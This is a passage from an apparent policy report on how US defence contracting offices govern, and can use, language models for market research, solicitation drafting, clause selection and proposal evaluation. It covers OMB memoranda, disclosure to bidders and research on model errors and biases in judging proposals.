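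| Train operators | Teach evaluators how this particular tool fails, as well as how to use it |
| Provide human oversight | Make named people responsible for the findings and able to reject them |
| Offer remedies or appeals | Rely on debriefings and protests, if a person can review the finding in time |
| Take feedback from users and the public | Let evaluators and, where appropriate, companies report errors |

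These controls would be useful, even though Vought leaves much of the detail to agencies and sets no minimum accuracy rate, for example. Agencies that lack access to a commercial model's code or data can test it by asking it questions and examining the answers, so a vendor's secrecy doesn't justify skipping the test. The appeals practice refers to "individuals", and Vought lets agencies adapt an existing process. If a company asked for a remedy, an agency would probably point to the existing protest system.

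Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using that AI function. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies running these pilots must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who interact with the AI opt out.

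The exemption could matter a good deal in the Army, which is testing several tools. It makes sense for a test on old proposals, where nobody can lose a contract. But in a live competition, an error in a pilot can harm a bidder as much as an error in a finished product.

A chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within thirty days.

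### What binds the Defense Department

M-25-21 covers the Defense Department and the military services, with some exceptions. Other agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list, but the Defense Department is exempt. Unlike other large agencies, it also does not have to describe its current and planned uses in a public AI strategy. A company bidding for an Army contract therefore cannot count on finding a public record of whether the buying office uses an AI model.

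The inventory exemption does not cover the minimum practices. A defence contracting office with a high-impact use must still test the tool, assess its impact and follow the other minimum practices. The department must also publish, as far as the law allows, a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. If it has no such waivers or decisions in force, it must say so publicly.

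Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, including several in the Defense Department, such as the National Security Agency. The memorandum also does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified networks but not normally ordinary business software. Most unclassified contract-writing tools should therefore fall under M-25-21, while a model on a classified network that helps evaluate a secret programme would not.

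Even where the policy binds the department, a losing bidder may struggle to use it in a protest, because Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. A protester could still cite an agency's failure to test its tool as evidence that a finding was unreasonable, but would have difficulty winning solely because the agency breached the memorandum.

### Who gives approval

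Approval can mean different things. Cybersecurity officials authorise a system to handle certain kinds of information, as they did for the models on GenAI.mil. Vought treats accepting the risk of a particular use as a separate step that does not replace this authorisation. Agencies should leave the decision to accept that risk to trained, accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level, preferably those responsible for the result of the work.

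M-25-21 requires the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use to sign the impact assessment and see the independent reviewer's comments. It does not require that signature or review for other uses, so a contracting manager under pressure to make an award could decide whether the board may use a model to finish sooner. Neither M-25-21 nor the FAR provisions on inherently governmental work and independent judgement name an official who must approve the use of a model on each purchase.

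An evaluator with a GenAI.mil account has access to an authorised model, but access alone does not establish that the board may use it to write findings. Separate confidentiality law also limits who may see the bids. The contracting officer and selection authority should decide together, before proposals arrive, which tasks the board may give to a model, because they will have to defend the award.

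### Why "unbiased AI" terms do not fill the gap

The contract language for AI that the department issued in October 2026 governs a different relationship, the one between agencies and the vendors that sell them language models. It follows OMB memorandum M-26-04, which requires those models to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer does not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model. Vendors must also provide information about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report answers that breach the principles.

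Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported that the Pentagon's language is broad, could be applied unevenly by officials, and might deter smaller companies new to defence work. The General Services Administration had issued its own clause for AI purchases shortly before. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some commenters on earlier versions were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

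These terms bind the company that sells the model, but they do not determine whether an evaluator may use it to draft a weakness, whether she must check the draft, or whether bidders should be told. A politically neutral model can still report that a company has not hired its mechanics when page 31 lists all of them. The department might complain to the vendor that such an answer was untruthful, but the company that lost the contract is not a party to the department's agreement with the vendor.

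OMB had already issued two memoranda on buying AI, M-24-18 under President Biden and its replacement, M-25-22, under President Trump. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argued that both identified some of the right problems but did not solve them. Its main concern was agencies that use AI to write regulations, but using AI in contracting raises a similar problem. An agency can buy a model on good terms and still have no rule for relying on it in a decision that someone may challenge.

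### Whether bidders must know

None of the rules above requires a solicitation to disclose that evaluators may use AI. US Special Operations Command, which equips the military's special forces, disclosed it anyway in notice H9240026RE001, for a contract under which it could place orders over time. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an analysis by Burr & Forman, a law firm that represents contractors, quotes the terms. The command might use AI to summarise proposals, check whether they met the requirements, and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk".

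The command reserved "all final evaluation judgments and source selection decisions" to government personnel and promised not to delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool. That matches the FAR's division between assistance and decision, but the word "final" still allows a model to make the first judgement about a bid. Burr & Forman object that strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award in a best-value tradeoff. This slightly overstates their role, since price also counts, but an evaluator who starts from the tool's list of strengths and weaknesses may never look for a strength that it missed.

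The notice also described the tool as "an output-only system" whose report data the command would not save. Deleting the output may reduce the risk of a leak, but it also means that nobody can compare a false finding with what the tool produced. The command disclosed more about its use of AI than it had to, but bidders would have had little to examine afterwards.

Some evaluators may use AI without their agency's knowledge. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) calls this unofficial use "shadow AI", such as when an evaluator asks a chatbot to compare bids or draft the board's report. The article warns that agencies are unlikely to volunteer that it happened and advises companies to look for signs of it in their debriefings, but it does not show how common the practice is. An agency cannot disclose AI use that its managers do not know about, so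 a duty to disclose would work only if the evaluators themselves had to report their use.

### The argument over a new rule

Pressure for a specific rule grew in the autumn, when industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council to set standards for AI in federal procurement (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, October 27, 2026). The FAR still had no rule on how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids.

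A reasonable argument for leaving the FAR unchanged is that agencies must already evaluate bids rationally, consistently and by the criteria in the solicitation. National Law Review shows how ordinary protest grounds would cover a model's typical mistakes. If a model penalises a bidder for lacking something the RFP didn't require, the agency has used an unstated criterion. If the model invents a flaw, the finding is unreasonable, just as it would be if a person had invented it. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, went further and told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed AI output, and that poorly documented review will look arbitrary. He is predicting how judges will apply the existing standard.

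Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. The Air Force's NIPRGPT lasted about eighteen months, and GenAI.mil added new models within its first year. A regulation written for the chatbots of 2024 might be of little use for today's agents, which can carry out a series of tasks. The overhaul also aims to reduce rules. The executive order behind it, which Edwards quotes, limits the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or otherwise necessary for purposes such as simplicity, effective procurement and national security. Supporters of an AI rule would have to show that it meets that test.

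Existing duties help a bidder only if it can find out what happened, which weakens the case against a rule. Burr & Forman describe a protest by Salient CRGT, which GAO decided in January 2026. The company alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators, then abandoned the argument, apparently because it lacked the information to support it. A company can sometimes disprove a finding by pointing to its own proposal, but it is much less likely to discover that a model overlooked one of its strengths or gave a competitor credit for something missing from that competitor's proposal.

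A short disclosure rule would address that problem without needing to be rewritten for each new model. It could require the solicitation to state which evaluation tasks AI may perform and the agency to record what the AI did. The lawyer Alan Chvotkin told Federal News Network that he hoped the TRAX case would lead to this kind of disclosure, including the steps people take to validate the results. He expected the information to have little effect on how companies write their proposals, and agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot" when asked.

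The Defense Department has its own supplement to the regulation, so it could act without waiting for the FAR Council. In February 2026 it asked contractors to suggest ideas for a second phase of regulatory reform, according to the Defense Acquisition Regulations System. It could also start with a standard paragraph for solicitations, as Special Operations Command did, as long as offices keep the tool's output.

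## Researching the market and drafting the solicitation

Officials have to decide what the government buys and approve the criteria for judging bids, but they can use a language model for much of the research and writing. It works best on one small task at a time, when staff supply the relevant facts and check each result before using it. If they ask it to write a request for proposals for generator maintenance without supplying those facts, it will fill every gap with wording typical of such documents, and the draft will look complete.

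Novak, Bouffard and Miles (2025) estimated in *Accelerating the Future* that drafting requirements needs a high level of human oversight, while market research and matching clauses to contracts need little. They and their co-authors, from the nonprofit MITRE and a defence industry association, drew on a one-day symposium in October 2024 and interviews with experts. They did not test any tools, and said the estimates still needed validation. An earlier MITRE paper, *Enhancing Acquisition Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Barlow, Forbes and colleagues, 2024), also surveyed the field and described twenty possible uses for 2035. The low ratings for market research and clause matching are doubtful, because a missing supplier or an outdated clause is easy to overlook.

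### Finding suppliers and prices

The contracting specialist should first give the model a short description of the need, including quantities, location, dates and any limits on who can do the work, such as a security clearance requirement. The model should be able to search the web, because companies merge, close and change what they sell. She should then ask for a table of possible suppliers that lists the evidence that each company does this kind of work, the page where that evidence appears and the page's date.

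The specialist opens every link and looks up every company on SAM.gov, where firms register to sell to the government. An invented supplier is usually easy to spot because the link is dead or leads to another firm, and no registration matches the name. A real company in the wrong business, such as one that sells generators but does not repair them, is harder to spot, but a phone call will settle the question. Jewell warns that a model can give an unfounded answer when its training contains nothing relevant to a novel idea, so the specialist should be most careful when looking for suppliers of new technology.

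Leaving a real supplier out of a market research report can do more harm than including an invented one. Web searches favour companies with a large online presence, and a small firm with a one-page website may never appear. If the report names only one capable company, the office may decide to buy from it without competition. Novak and colleagues expect AI to reduce such purchases by finding more vendors, which is plausible if the specialist does not rely on the model's list alone. She should also search the registrations by type of work and post a request for information. A model can then sort the companies' answers into a table with page references. If a cell is blank, she needs to check whether the company did not answer or the model missed the answer.

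For each price, the model should report the date, the quantity and what is included. If one company charges $900 for a quarterly service visit and another charges $3,000 a year, a table that lists the two figures without converting them would make the first look far cheaper, though it comes to $3,600 a year. The specialist should convert every price to the same unit and check whether it includes parts and emergency calls.

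Vendors say the time savings are large. Krishnanath (2025), an executive at TechSur, estimates in *AcquireAI*, a case study of a product the company is developing, that AI search and summaries can cut research time by more than half. The specialist still has to make the calls and look up the companies herself.

### Turning a need into a performance work statement

Before anyone opens a drafting tool, the unit should write a numbered fact sheet listing what it has, what result it needs, how fast, at what hours, and what the government will supply. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) distinguishes developing an acquisition strategy from writing it down. AI can save much of the writing time, but people have to weigh the alternatives and the priorities of those involved. The same is true of a requirement, since a model cannot work out from a template, for example, how long a radar can run without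 power.

The specialist gives the model the fact sheet and the current template. She asks for one requirement per sentence, each with a standard an inspector can measure and the number of the fact that supports it. Where a fact is missing, the model should leave a blank and add a question for the unit, because otherwise it will probably supply a typical figure.

Many offices will also want to give the model the old contract, which may be their best description of the work but is also the source of many errors. Reviewers can often spot a copied requirement because it mentions a demolished building or a past date, but sometimes the only sign is that nobody in the unit can explain why it is there. It is safer to draft from the fact sheet first, then ask the model to list what the old contract contains that the new draft lacks, so the unit can decide on each item.

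An old contract can also bias the new draft towards the company that holds it. If the contract required four mechanics on every shift, the draft may too, even though another company could meet the response time with remote sensors and a smaller crew. Requiring experience at this particular base has the same effect. Wording that favours a brand is easiest to detect by searching the web for the draft's technical description. If the dimensions and features match one product's data sheet, the specialist should ask the unit which of them it needs.

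Vague standards are a third problem. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) compared legal clauses written by several models and found that safety clauses typically lacked audits, escalation steps and a clear division of responsibility, while warranty clauses typically left performance standards undefined. These were commercial clauses, but a work statement can fail in the same way. For example, if the requirement is "The contractor shall respond promptly," an inspector cannot tell when the contractor has broken it.

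Some developers divide the work between several agents. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Rapid Statement of Work Generation* (2025) describes a system for businesses in which one agent drafts, another checks the text against legal requirements, and a third formats and validates it. The reported savings cover only drafting. In early tests, this system cut drafting time by more than 80 per cent, and Krishnanath reports a saving of 80 to 90 per cent on the first draft of RFP sections written with TechSur's own prototype.

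*Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026), by a rival vendor, argues against using AI to generate whole documents. It describes software that Haroun's company, Eudia, is developing with the Air Force's 39th Contracting Squadron in Türkiye. The unit and the contracting officer write the document, and the software flags gaps and risky wording with a citation for each. Haroun argues mainly that contracting officers are accountable for what they sign and may struggle to explain a document they only prompted an AI to write.

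That argument is strongest for a justification, which exists to give the official's reasoning, and weaker for a work statement, because many units write poor ones. Desjarlais and colleagues saw AI as a way to help such units complete their documents before sending them to the contracting office, and suggested starting with purchases under $250,000, where the stakes are lower. A numbered fact sheet addresses much of Haroun's concern, since the unit does the thinking and can trace each sentence to its own decision.

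### Choosing clauses

Most clauses in a federal contract are official text that the contracting officer normally has to use word for word. Which clauses apply depends on the contract's type and value, where the contractor will work, and many other facts. The correct version of a clause can change just because the winner turns out to be a university.

Gill (2026), in *How to Improve Contract Clause Logic Software Automation*, reports that contracting officers who select clauses by hand often copy pages of them from an old contract, which brings in obsolete versions and misses new ones. A missing clause can lead to a bid protest. Gill cites one in which an agency had omitted the clause that limits how much work a small business may pass to subcontractors. Without it, the agency could not easily ensure that small businesses did most of the work, as the law required.

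A chat model can make this worse. Gill, a procurement technology specialist at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, finds that chat tools depart from official wording and have trouble distinguishing between versions, such as a standard FAR clause and its replacement under the overhaul. He also says they usually produce only a few pages at a time. Current models can write much more, but that does not solve the wording problem. Software can copy the clause exactly from an official database, so there is no reason to have a model rewrite it.

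The Defense Department already has a rule-based tool for selecting clauses, the Clause Logic Service. Contracting staff answer a set of questions, and the tool returns the clauses that the rules prescribe. A model can find the answers in the draft and give page references, so the specialist can confirm them before she enters them. She then checks each clause's number, date and version against the official text, and whether the department has issued a deviation that changes it. A file comparison will show any altered words. An outdated clause usually has an old date beside its title, and an invented one has a number that isn't in any official database.

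The IRS has used software to check clauses since 2017. The tool scans a draft for 114 facts that determine which clauses apply, so users don't have to answer about a hundred questions. Gill, who started the project, says staff have used it to find and correct more than 200,000 clause errors. However, the tool matches only exact keywords, so it could miss facts that are worded differently. He therefore recommends that AI interpret the document, fixed rules select the clauses, and nobody edit the official text.

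### Writing bidder instructions and evaluation criteria

The specialist should draft the instructions and evaluation criteria after the work statement, because they depend on it. She gives the model the approved statement, the department's source selection procedures and the factors officials have chosen. Before asking for any prose, she asks for a table with a row for each criterion. The columns list the requirement the criterion tests, the instruction on what bidders should submit, and how evaluators will distinguish a good answer from an adequate one.

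Empty cells in the table show where the instructions to bidders and the evaluation criteria don't match. If a criterion has no matching instruction, evaluators will look for material that nobody asked bidders to provide. If an instruction has no matching criterion, companies will write pages that cannot affect the award. Someone also has to check that the relative importance of the factors is the same everywhere it appears. The model can fill in the table, but officials should decide what belongs in it, because the choice of criteria determines which qualities the government will pay more for.

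*Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors* (2023) tested how contracting professionals judge evaluation factors written by a model. Hedgepeth and Tagatac, Air Force captains studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, analysed a survey of 24 Air Force civilian contracting staff at George Mason University. All 24 read part of a real work statement for maintaining fuel facilities at two bases in Spain. Eleven then read the evaluation factors from the actual solicitation, and the other thirteen read factors written by ChatGPT 3.5. None of them knew at first which set they had. They rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

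| Statement | Human-written factors | ChatGPT 3.5 factors |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria are clear | 4.45 | 2.92 |
| They represent the work statement | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| They would allow a best-value decision | 3.55 | 2.38 |
| I am confident in them | 3.45 | 2.15 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Readers of the AI version complained that it was generic, was not clearly tied to the work statement, and did not define which past contracts counted as recent or relevant. But the human version did not do well either, with average confidence below neutral.

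The survey then told each person that either a human or AI had written the factors, which was false for about half of them. Average confidence rose slightly among people told that the author was human and fell slightly among those told that it was AI. Neither change was statistically significant, and only five of the 24 people changed their confidence rating. The test is therefore much better evidence that the document was weak than that people were prejudiced against AI.

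Even the evidence on quality should be read with some caution. Before seeing any criteria, the people who would get the AI version rated their understanding of the work statement almost a point lower than the other group did. That difference was not significant, but they may have been harsher or more confused from the start. The human version also fills about eleven pages of the thesis's appendices and the AI version five, so some of the complaints about missing detail may reflect length. Nineteen students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School who took a similar survey also had less confidence in the AI version, but they rated the two versions almost equally on how well they represented the work statement.

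ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and its scores should not guide a decision about current models. Hedgepeth and Tagatac thought that Claude, which came out during their project, wrote much better factors, though they did not test it. The complaints are still useful as a checklist for any draft. One lesson from the drafting also still applies. The model's first attempt was clearly unsuitable for a defence purchase, but it improved after they gave it the department's source selection procedures. They also recommended keeping the prompts, which would let a later reader see what the model had to work from.

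### Checking the whole package

Once every document is in its final form, a model can compare them. The specialist should ask it to look for one kind of contradiction at a time and quote both conflicting passages, because a request to "check for errors" is too broad. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) sorts the errors that models make when they read contracts into four groups, which offer a practical way to divide the work. It tests recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 510 commercial contracts.

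| Type of error | What to look for in the package |
|---|---|
| Numbers | A quantity, limit or unit that differs between documents |
| Dates and deadlines | A deadline that the source only implies, or that runs from a different event |
| Obligations | "Shall" that has become "may", or a condition that has disappeared |
| Outside facts | A statement that comes from the model's training and appears in none of the documents |

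Obligations deserve the most review time because they account for 27 of the 41 clause types in the contracts and because a dropped condition is harder to notice than a changed number. A rule-based checker can compare the numbers and dates.

Nangia and Wardwell (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, tested this kind of review with NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that has since closed. The two Navy officials wrote the paper with two employees of Avum, a contractor that develops procurement software. They gave the chatbot the Navy's template for justifying a purchase without full competition, along with real justifications, and compared its comments with those of Navy reviewers. The chatbot matched four of the reviewers' five comments on one justification and six of seven on another.

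The model missed one comment in each document, so its score rose from 80 to 86 per cent only because the second document had drawn more comments. The team read the rise as a sign that the model was learning from earlier reviews, but two documents are too few to show a trend. The percentages also leave out unnecessary comments, and a model that finds six real problems along with forty imaginary ones may not save a reviewer any time. Because the team used annotated and finished packages as reference material, a stronger test would use packages whose reviews the system had never received.

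The same project found that the reliability of a clause check depends on how complete the file is. The team gave NIPRGPT structured data from contract awards, which left out some clauses in attachments and clauses included only by reference. As a result, the model flagged some clauses as possibly missing when the full contract might have contained them. For a contract that reimbursed the company's costs, the model listed the fixed-price versions of two clauses "or the appropriate" alternative. Specialists then had to consult the whole contract, and they found wrong references and missing language in the model's results.

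In another part of the project, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite graded an acquisition plan from A to F on each item in the Navy's template. The software added a certainty score based on perplexity, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities across the grades. If the model gives grade *i* a probability *pᵢ*, perplexity is the exponential of −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*. It equals 1 when one grade has all the probability and 5 when all five grades are equally likely. Nangia and Wardwell suggest that reviewers could concentrate on the low grades and spend less time on sections that the model marks as compliant with high certainty. That is risky because certainty does not measure accuracy. The model can give an A with near-total certainty to a section that is missing an approval, and reviewers would then be less likely to catch the error.

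Haroun estimates that Eudia's software, used at scale, could cut a contracting squadron's average lead time by about 31 per cent. This is a vendor's projection, and an office should not plan around it until someone has measured the result. For now, the better reason to use a model as a reviewer is that it may find a contradiction that tired people missed. The Navy test shows that a model can miss things too, so its review should be in addition to the human one.

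### A worked example

Consider again the base that needs five years of generator maintenance. The unit's fact sheet has four lines:

1. The base has 40 standby diesel generators of three makes.
2. Each one needs an inspection every month and a test under load once a year.
3. If one fails, at any hour on any day, a mechanic must arrive within 4 hours and have it running within 24.
4. The contractor supplies parts, and the Army supplies fuel.

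The specialist gives the model this sheet and the expiring contract as a guide to style. The left-hand column shows the model's draft, which is invented but realistic.

| AI draft | Corrected text |
|---|---|
| The contractor shall maintain 46 standby generators. | The contractor shall maintain the 40 standby generators listed in Attachment 1. |
| It shall inspect each generator monthly and test it under load annually in accordance with Army Regulation 999-4, using Korvane diagnostic software. | It shall inspect each generator monthly and test it under load annually, following the manufacturer's manual. |
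| Following a failure, a mechanic should arrive within 4 business hours. | After the Army reports a failure, at any hour on any day, a mechanic shall arrive within 4 hours. The contractor shall have the generator running within 24 hours of the report. |
| All mechanics shall have two years' experience at this installation. | All mechanics shall have two years' experience of servicing diesel generators. |
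| The contractor shall supply all parts. | The contractor shall supply all parts. The Army will supply fuel. |
| *Instruction:* Describe your staffing plan in no more than ten pages. | *Instruction:* In no more than ten pages, describe your staffing plan and how you will keep parts in stock for each make. |
| *Criterion:* The government will evaluate staffing and the availability of spare parts. | *Criterion:* The government will evaluate how reliably the staffing and parts plans would meet the 4-hour and 24-hour limits. |

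The draft reads well, and a hurried reviewer might pass it. Three checks expose the faults.

The specialist first traces each requirement in the draft to the fact sheet, then each fact to a requirement. The figure of 46 isn't on the sheet. It came from the old contract, and the unit confirms that it has since scrapped six generators. The words "business" and "should" weaken the response-time requirement, and the draft leaves out the 24-hour limit and the Army's promise of fuel. The sheet also doesn't mention Korvane or experience at the base. Korvane is software the current contractor uses, but the unit doesn't need it. When the specialist asks about the experience requirement, the unit explains that it wants people who know diesel generators, wherever they learned to work on them.

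Next she looks up every outside reference. The Army's list of publications has no Regulation 999-4, and the unit says its mechanics follow the manufacturers' manuals. She should not ask the model to confirm the regulation, because it may produce a convincing summary of a document that does not exist.

Finally, she checks the criterion against the instructions. The criterion covers spare parts, but the draft does not require bidders to discuss them. Evaluators could therefore assign a weakness to a company that followed the instructions exactly, because it left out its parts plan. The corrected criterion also refers to the two time limits, so evaluators have a reason to prefer one plan over another.

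### How an early error spreads

Suppose the office had posted a response time of 4 business hours and, like the AI draft, had set no deadline for the repair itself. A company planning to work only weekdays from eight to five could meet the requirement at a low price. A competitor with mechanics on call at night would cost more, and evaluators would have little basis in the RFP for crediting the extra coverage. If they marked down the cheaper company for having no night crew, they would be applying an unstated criterion, and the company could protest.

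Someone could have corrected both faults in the draft in a minute, but if left in, they would continue to cause problems after award. If a generator failed at six on a Saturday morning, the mechanic would not have to arrive until noon on Monday, 54 hours later. The Army could ask for night cover, but it would have to negotiate the price with a company that no longer had competitors.

Defense Acquisition Magazine makes a similar point about larger programmes, where an approved strategy is difficult and costly to change because the RFP, the source selection plan and other documents all follow from it. A single wrong fact also becomes harder to correct as the process advances. Before the office posts the solicitation, a correction takes an edit and perhaps another review. Afterwards, the office has to issue an amendment and may have to give bidders more time. Once proposals are in, companies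 may also have to revise their plans and prices.

Drafting software can spread an error faster than people would. A tool that carries every change through the package, as the Army's prototypes are meant to, will also copy a wrong number into the cost estimate and the quality plan. A consistency check won't detect the error because the documents will all agree. Someone in the unit therefore has to compare the fact sheet with the real equipment before the model writes anything, if necessary by counting the generators on the base.

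## Evaluating proposals with a language model

Unlike a mistake in a solicitation, which affects every company, a mistake in evaluation usually helps one bidder at another's expense. The harm depends on how much of the judgement evaluators leave to the model. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* calls for closer oversight as a tool's work moves from procedure towards subjective analysis. The table lists seven uses, beginning with those that leave most of the judgement to people.

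| Use | What an error does to a bidder | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that required parts are present | A false alarm may get a complete bid rejected; a false pass lets a rival compete with an incomplete one | Open the file for every item reported missing and for a sample of those reported present |
| Locating passages | The evaluator never sees the page that answers her question and records a gap | Search again in the bidder's own terms, and read the volume before recording that something is absent |
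| Summarising | A strength or a condition drops out of the version the board discusses | Have an evaluator list the main points from the proposal first, then compare |
| Proposing strengths and weaknesses | The bidder loses credit it earned or takes blame for a flaw it does not have | Check each finding against the cited page and the RFP, and look for strengths the list lacks |
| Drafting the evaluation narrative | The text exaggerates a finding or gives a reason no evaluator had | Trace each sentence to a finding the board has already recorded |
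| Scoring | The bid gets the wrong rating, with no sentence anyone can prove false | Repeat the run, and compare the result with scores that people gave independently |
| Ranking | The wrong company may win | Reverse the order of the bids, and ask which recorded difference supports each preference |

The best evidence is for using a model to check that a proposal contains its required parts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models for Poland's Public Procurement Office, which supports the chamber that hears disputes over public tenders. The models read 101 appeals and answered factual questions, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy on seven yes-or-no questions. At that rate, if errors fell at random, about one case in eleven would contain at least one wrong answer.

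A high accuracy rate is also weak evidence that a checker works when failures are rare. Only 4 per cent of the appeals in the Polish data were late, so a program that labelled every appeal as on time would have been right 96 per cent of the time and caught no late ones. Most bids likewise include the signed form, so an office should test a checker on old bids from which someone has removed required parts. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) describes a system that sends missing or uncertain facts to an expert, because a false pass can do more harm than a flag. In a competition, a false alarm can do just as much harm, since rejecting a complete bid removes a competitor.

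When a model only locates passages, the evaluator still reads the bidder's own words, whereas a summary replaces them with the model's. In a hypothetical case from George Mason University, an agency uses AI to summarise twenty cybersecurity proposals of several hundred pages each. Evaluators still read the proposals, but a losing bidder protests that the summaries left out important technical features described deep in its proposal. It would be hard to show whether any omission affected the evaluation, because an evaluator may have read about a feature in the proposal but worked from the summary when the board met days later.

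Lists of strengths and weaknesses save more time and carry more risk. Krishnanath reports that a model read five long proposals and quickly produced a matrix of strengths and weaknesses, which he calls a valuable starting point for evaluators. A board would need to know how many entries were false and how many real strengths were missing. To find out, it would need people to evaluate the same proposals without seeing the matrix.

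Having a model draft the narrative is safer if the board has agreed on its findings, because a reader can match each sentence to a finding. If the board has agreed only on a rating, the model will supply reasons for it, and these may sound better than the evaluators' own.

A score is harder to check than a finding because nobody can look it up in the proposal. Ranking also forces a choice between bids that may be about equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks and also score each answer separately. The average gap between the scores was under 0.4 points out of 10, but the models still picked winners, and not always the same ones.

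### How models misjudge proposals

The wording of an evaluator's question can lead a model to produce an unsupported finding. If she asks for the weaknesses in Alder's staffing plan, the model will probably list some, whether or not they are real. Burr & Forman warn about this tendency, called sycophancy, to tell users what they want to hear. It is safer to ask for every staffing commitment in the proposal, with page numbers, and then decide whether any of them is a weakness. She still has to check the model's answer against those pages, and TRAX alleges that nobody made this check.

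*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model misses by planting 42 kinds of defect in six real applications for UK engineering research grants, or in the funding calls they answered. Examples included inflated budgets, missing key staff and unexplained abbreviations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, caught 21 per cent of the defects overall. It caught about 29 per cent when it reviewed an application section by section, its best result, and about 17 per cent when it read the whole text at once, often more than 30,000 tokens. A method in which the model played five reviewers with different outlooks used much more computation but did no better.

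The model missed almost all problems of clarity, including every unexplained abbreviation. Thorne and colleagues think it inferred the missing meaning from context instead of reporting the gap. In a source selection, that would reward vagueness. If Alder wrote only that it would "maintain adequate night cover", the model might infer a sensible roster and credit the company with a plan it never offered. Today's larger models would very likely catch more than a fifth of the defects, but an office can run the same test on its own tool by planting flaws in old proposals.

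The order in which a model reads two texts can also change its verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on comparisons of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. If order had no effect, the answer shown first would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19 points away.

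Newer models do better on this test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. But the effect of order depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from neutral in the test by Norman and colleagues. When it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts in the two orders conflicted in 908 cases, and in 87 per cent of those it chose the second text both times. A board can avoid the problem by giving the model one proposal at a time, which also fits the board's duty to measure each bid against the RFP.

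Early AI judges had a well-known bias toward longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 models they tested. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that the bias is absent in the most advanced ones but strong in cheap ones. The results conflict on cheap models, so an office that uses one should test it for this bias, although page limits on proposals reduce the risk.

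Vendors also sell typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, and some evaluation software may use these instead of an ordinary language model. Lukassen and colleagues found them 37 times cheaper than the language models from 2026, but all eight they tested changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. On ordinary answers, the probabilities matched how often the models were right, but this did not protect against bias. An office should therefore ask vendors what kind of model a product contains.

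### A preference for machine-written text

Bidders also increasingly use AI to write their proposals. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, worry that government models will end up judging proposals drafted by industry's models, with little human judgement on either side. There is some experimental evidence that this could distort results. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected four one-page plans for each of eight research projects, one written by an expert and three by different AI models. Four human reviewers and two newer models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which.

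| Average score from | Plans written by people | Plans written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans most strongly on clarity and structure, and least on whether the methods suited the goal. Both gave their highest average to ChatGPT's plans, so there was no sign that a model favoured its own company's writing. The sample is small and the human reviewers often disagreed, so the AI plans may really have been clearer. Still, a difference of almost a full point on a five-point scale is enough to change a rating, and the bidder with the better writing software could benefit.

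Research on hiring has found similar preferences. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even after controlling for quality. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this preference made candidates who used the evaluator's model 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, finds that models prefer machine-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

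*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference of either kind when a model judged how relevant documents were to a search. A board therefore cannot assume that its tool does or doesn't have this bias. The board can test for it by having a model polish the wording of an old proposal without changing any commitment, then checking whether the tool's score rises.

### Criteria the solicitation never stated

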